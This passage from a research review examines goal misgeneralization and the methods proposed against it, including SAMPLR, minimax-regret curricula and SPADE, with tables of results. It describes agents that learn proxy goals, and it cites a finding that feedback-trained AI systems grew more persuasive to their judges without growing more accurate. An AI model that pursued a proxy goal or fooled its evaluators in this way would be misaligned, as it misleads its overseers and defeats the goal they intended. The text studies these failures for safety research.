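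The correct fruit affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are equivalent in this task. They differ in the driving experiment, where the car sees its track from above but can't see the ice, and can neither accelerate nor brake on an icy tile. All methods trained for 5 million steps on tracks with the Beta(1, 15) distribution of ice. They were then tested on Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks, first with the training distribution of ice and then with higher fixed rates. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with standard errors.

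| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust Prioritized Level Replay | Same, with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

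SAMPLR does as well as naive grounding on the training distribution of ice and better on icier tracks. Jiang and colleagues report statistically significant improvements at ice rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, though no method does well once most of the track is icy. Under the training distribution, Beta(1, 15), only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate of 40% or more. SAMPLR's advantage on these tracks is what you would hope for from a method that can train the agent on ice without teaching it to expect ice.

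Ordinary replay failed in the opposite way from the timid car. Its curriculum gave the car less ice than domain randomization did, probably because returns are larger on clear tracks and estimated regret grows with returns. The car still had the lowest average return of the four methods on the training distribution. Its gap to domain randomization is barely larger than the noise. The 75-point gap to naive grounding is much clearer, and that comparison is fairer because the two methods differ only in how the ice is chosen.

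The experiment was easier for SAMPLR than a real application would be, because the second simulator was a perfect model of the first and the program counted the icy tiles exactly. SAMPLR also took longer to train, 42 hours against 24 for the other methods. In one respect, though, the experiment was harder than the theory. The optimality result assumes an agent that can fully adjust its driving to how much ice it has already crossed. The car couldn't, because its driving network, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, works from the current picture and has no memory.

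### The right goal and the right expectations

In principle SAMPLR could give the mouse with a limited view both accurate beliefs and enough practice. At the junction, before the mouse has seen anything, 99% of its imagined mazes would have the cheese in the corner, so it would learn to look there first. In an empty corner, the posterior would put the cheese in the side room in every imagined maze. Domain randomization puts the mouse in front of an empty corner in at most 1% of runs, but a curriculum could do so in half of them. The mouse would then get the practice it needs in leaving the corner without learning to expect an empty one. The program would still have to detect that the mouse does badly there, and the estimator used in SAMPLR's experiments, positive value loss, adds nothing to a run's score when the mouse does worse than predicted.

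The second requirement is harder to meet. Goal misgeneralization matters most when revealing levels are far more common in deployment than the designer foresaw. If the designer knew the deployment frequencies, they could train on them. Otherwise they will probably give SAMPLR the training frequencies, and the agent's beliefs will then be accurate for training but not for deployment.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong guess. If the mouse expects the cheese in the corner and every deployment maze has it in the side room, the mouse still eats and loses only 0.17 per maze, compared with 0.91 for the corner-seeking mouse. The car that expects 1% ice and meets 10% averages −0.10, when driving slowly would have earned 0.30. The designer's estimate of 1% could be six times too low before driving slowly became the better policy, but that figure comes entirely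 from the invented scores.

Related work has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, argue that automatic curricula for robots widen the gap between simulated and real tasks, so they keep the simulated mix of tasks close to the real one. On a navigation benchmark, their robots had a success rate 6.8% higher than with a leading curriculum method and 6.5% higher than with a curriculum designed by experts. Their method also relies on knowing something about the real mix. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) identifies the same kind of shift in unsupervised environment design, but examines whether techniques that stabilize a network's training help it keep adapting as the levels change. No published experiment seems to test SAMPLR, or any other way of grounding an agent's beliefs, with a proxy goal competing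 against the intended one.

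## What the remedy assumes, and the evidence outside small mazes

Minimax-regret training can fail even for an agent that sees everything around it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their proposal assumes that the designer can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary identifies them, and that the reward in those levels favours the intended goal. Both assumptions hold by construction in their mazes, where a program can put the cheese on any square and the reward depends only on the cheese. Neither assumption is guaranteed elsewhere, and no study outside small mazes seems to have tested whether this kind of training changes an agent's goal.

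### Training has to reach the revealing levels

If every maze the designer can build has the cheese in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese both have zero regret in all of them. Both satisfy the minimax-regret objective, so searching these mazes cannot separate them. In the maze experiments, ACCEL got past this problem only when its edits could move the cheese.

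*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. In one of its examples, an agent learns to label things from a human engineer's training data. Even if every training label is correct, the agent may learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These two policies agree throughout training but differ on adversarial code, where the engineer's label is wrong.

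Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that designers can usually train in a very wide range of situations. They point to simulators, generative models that produce interactive environments, and world models, which learn to predict what happens next so that an agent can practise on the predictions. All of these leave some situations out. A simulator varies only what its programmer thought to vary, and a world model trained only on recordings of mazes with cheese in the corner is unlikely to generate mazes with cheese anywhere else.

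A generator that can produce a huge range of environments may also use little of that range. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote its own training environments as computer programs, which can express almost any task. With freshly sampled documents to draw on, the model produced the equivalent of about 68 different environments per hundred. Without the documents the figure was 4, and at one point the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

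### Asking for help when no revealing level is available

If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the agent needs some other protection against goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Trinh and colleagues (2024), who studied how an agent can detect that its situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do, when each request carries a penalty.

Suppose that asking lowers the mouse's reward by 0.05 and ignoring the cheese lowers it by 0.91. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the mouse is about to ignore the cheese is above roughly 5.5%. That chance is hard to estimate. A detector of hesitation would find none before the corner-seeking mouse reached the empty corner, because the mouse knows its route. A detector of unfamiliar mazes would flag every maze, because the walls are always new. To be useful, it would have to treat a new cheese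 position as important and a new wall position as routine, which is close to specifying the goal.

An expert's answer also corrects only one decision. Unless the designer trains the agent on the answers, the agent will go to the corner again the next time it doesn't ask.

Another approach is to make the intended goal easier for the network to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe work by Starace (2023) that uses natural-language task descriptions to push the agent's inductive bias towards that goal. In principle this could help even without revealing levels, because it affects which of several equally successful policies training tends to find.

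### The reward has to be right in rare cases

Suppose the programmer wrote the reward when the cheese was always in the corner, and the program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner square. Nobody notices the error because the reward is correct in every ordinary maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to it has a regret of 0.91 under the written reward, while a mouse that goes to the corner has none. The adversary would then present these mazes until the mouse stopped going to the cheese.

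Minimax-regret training responds to a rare mistake in the reward as strongly as to a rare correct signal. Suppose the reward is wrong in one maze in a million. A mouse that always goes to the cheese loses less than a millionth of its average return, so it counts as trained under expected-return training. It does not count as trained under minimax-regret training with a tolerance of 0.01, because its regret in the faulty maze is 0.91.

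Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and still encourage safe behaviour there. They cite inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. It treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and doesn't take it literally in new ones.

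In the mouse example, suppose the designer isn't sure whether the cheese or the corner matters once they are apart, and measures regret under whichever goal makes it larger. A mouse that pursues only one of them has a regret of 0.91, while one that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese twenty moves late has a regret of 0.17, so the uncertainty favours a cautious policy.

Caution works less well in the environment with the cheese and the dish, where touching either one ends the run. If each is ten moves away and either could be the right one, the mouse can do no better than choose at random. This leaves an irreducible regret of about 0.46, which could lead to regret stagnation.

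For language models, the reward may be least reliable in the distinguishing levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without becoming more accurate, and classes this as goal misspecification. If the proxy goal is to look correct, the distinguishing levels are those where a wrong answer fools the evaluator and is rewarded. Finding more of these levels would reinforce the proxy unless someone else could judge the answers. The engineer in the labelling example has the same problem, since the cases that would reveal the wrong goal are the ones the engineer gets wrong.

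### Which goal an agent learns in other mazes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers independent evidence about how agents acquire goals, though again from small mazes. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. Training had one or two stages of 3 million steps each, so an agent might learn to find a blue diamond and then a red cross. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward. After training, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

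The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' earlier maze experiments, agents tended to choose by colour instead, so neither feature is always easier to learn.

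Goals from the first stage often persisted. The agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still tended to seek blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature even more and learned less about the new one. For example, after training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. Its average prediction error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.20 for a version that used only the last training stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

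The study neither supports nor contradicts the idea that rarity decides which goal an agent learns, because Brown and Young never varied how rare the revealing mazes were. In mazes with a single object, its colour and shape always go together, so no maze reveals which one the agent is pursuing. When a distractor shares the goal's colour, every maze in that stage reveals it. Brown and Young did not test the proportions in between, where the 2025 maze experiments found the difference between training methods.

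The results do bear on a question Theorem 1 leaves open, which is what training tends to find when several policies score equally well. They also suggest a difficulty for the remedy, because the agent may already have a settled preference for the proxy by the time an adversary finds its first revealing level. This did not stop ACCEL with exact regret in the 2025 mazes, even when revealing levels were rarest. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and used one type of network and one learning algorithm, so it isn't clear how generally such a preference persists.

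### A regret signal for language models

SPADE is the closest thing to minimax-regret training at a larger scale. One language model plays two roles. As the designer, it writes an environment, including its rules and rewards, along with a hint about how to succeed. As the agent, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. Liu and colleagues estimate regret as the difference in average reward:

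$$\text{estimated regret} = \text{average reward with the hint} - \text{average reward without it}.$$

In one environment the average rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65. If the agent does equally well or equally badly with and without the hint, the regret estimate is zero, so the designer gains nothing from environments that are too easy or impossible.

A hint could help where max-latest fails. Even if the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, following a hint to go there could show that a return of 0.91 was possible. This works only if the hint points to the intended goal. In SPADE the same network writes the hint and follows it, so a network that had learned to value the corner might recommend going there. The mouse would then earn nothing with or without the hint, so the estimated regret would be zero. PAIRED can fail in the same way when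 both of its agents seek the corner.

Regret also has a weight of only 0.4 in the reward that trains the designer. The other 0.6 rewards environments that the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time, a criterion that resembles learnability.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on generated games and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. They compared SPADE with training on a fixed pool of games that the same model had written beforehand and with RLVE, an existing set of hand-built environments. The table shows the average score before training and each method's gain in points.

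| Model size (parameters) | Score before training | Gain with a fixed pool | Gain with RLVE | Gain with SPADE | SPADE's regret estimate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | Below zero for long stretches |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | Below zero for long stretches |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 8.1 | Stayed positive |

The largest model gained 8.1 points with the regret-based reward, but only 5.7 when that reward was replaced with a measure of how far the agent's success departed from its recent average. Regret therefore seems to be a useful part of the signal, but the comparison was between the full mixture and the alternative, so it doesn't show what regret achieves alone.

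These benchmarks measure skill. Liu and colleagues did not set a proxy goal against an intended one, so a higher score shows that the model solves more problems, but not which goal it would pursue if the two diverged. The designer also writes the reward code, and the checks that Liu and colleagues describe mostly test whether an environment runs and whether the agent can complete it. They don't establish whether the reward matches what a person would want.

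No one seems to have published a test of minimax-regret training on the goals of language-model agents or deployed systems, though one could exist in such a large literature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in such agents, discusses other remedies, including process reward models, which score intermediate reasoning steps, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. The evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The experiments the survey cites for Constitutional AI don't establish that it works on long tasks either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the agent that ran past the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization.

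### Whether stronger systems make stronger adversaries

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax-regret training should become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret.

Some of the evidence fits this. In the mazes, the regret-based methods with the strongest search and the exact regret estimate were the most reliable. In SPADE, the largest model gained the most and was the only one whose regret estimate stayed positive.

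But a stronger search helps only if the regret estimate is good enough to guide it, as ACCEL's poor results with max-latest in keys and chests showed. The SPADE comparison also covers only three models, which differ in more than size. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model used a thinking mode that the other two did not. SPADE's lead over RLVE grew from 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters to 5.3 at 30 billion, but about a third of the growth came from RLVE doing worse.

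The agent also improves along with the adversary, and in SPADE they are the same network. A larger model may write harder environments and still share the agent's error about the intended goal. None of these experiments tested whether larger systems learn the intended goal more often, so that claim remains a reasonable conjecture.

Regret-based training could make outcomes worse if the adversary finds difficult ordinary levels but misses the revealing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a more general concern from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*: a technique that makes an agent more robustly capable without preventing goal misgeneralization could do harm, because the agent would use its extra ability to pursue the wrong goal.

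Regret is a poor measure of that danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that distance from the best possible return doesn't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disaster. They mention the 2025 maze study only under related work, as an example of research that measures performance by regret, and don't test or build on its result.

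They compare an agent's performance with two other values. The baseline value, *V*₀, is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *V*₁, is the return from a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, roughly what would remain if the benefits of past and continuing human effort disappeared. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

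$$V \le \eta\,V_1 + (1-\eta)\,V_0.$$

In their grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the return to 3.9 undoes half the benefit, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The earlier examples show that a policy with higher regret can do less harm. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.91 but does no harm, because its return of 0 is the same as having no mouse at all. The car that hedges against black ice has a lower regret, 0.66, but averages −0.36 on icy roads, which is worse than leaving it parked if a parked car scores 0.

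Low enough regret rules out harm in some cases. If the best policy beats not deploying the agent by more than ε, any policy within ε of the best is also better than not deploying it. In a level where the best policy is to do nothing, the same guarantee allows harm of up to ε. Mazes like the mouse's can't be used to test the worry about skill, because a skilful mouse that ends up in an empty corner scores the same as a clumsy one or no mouse.
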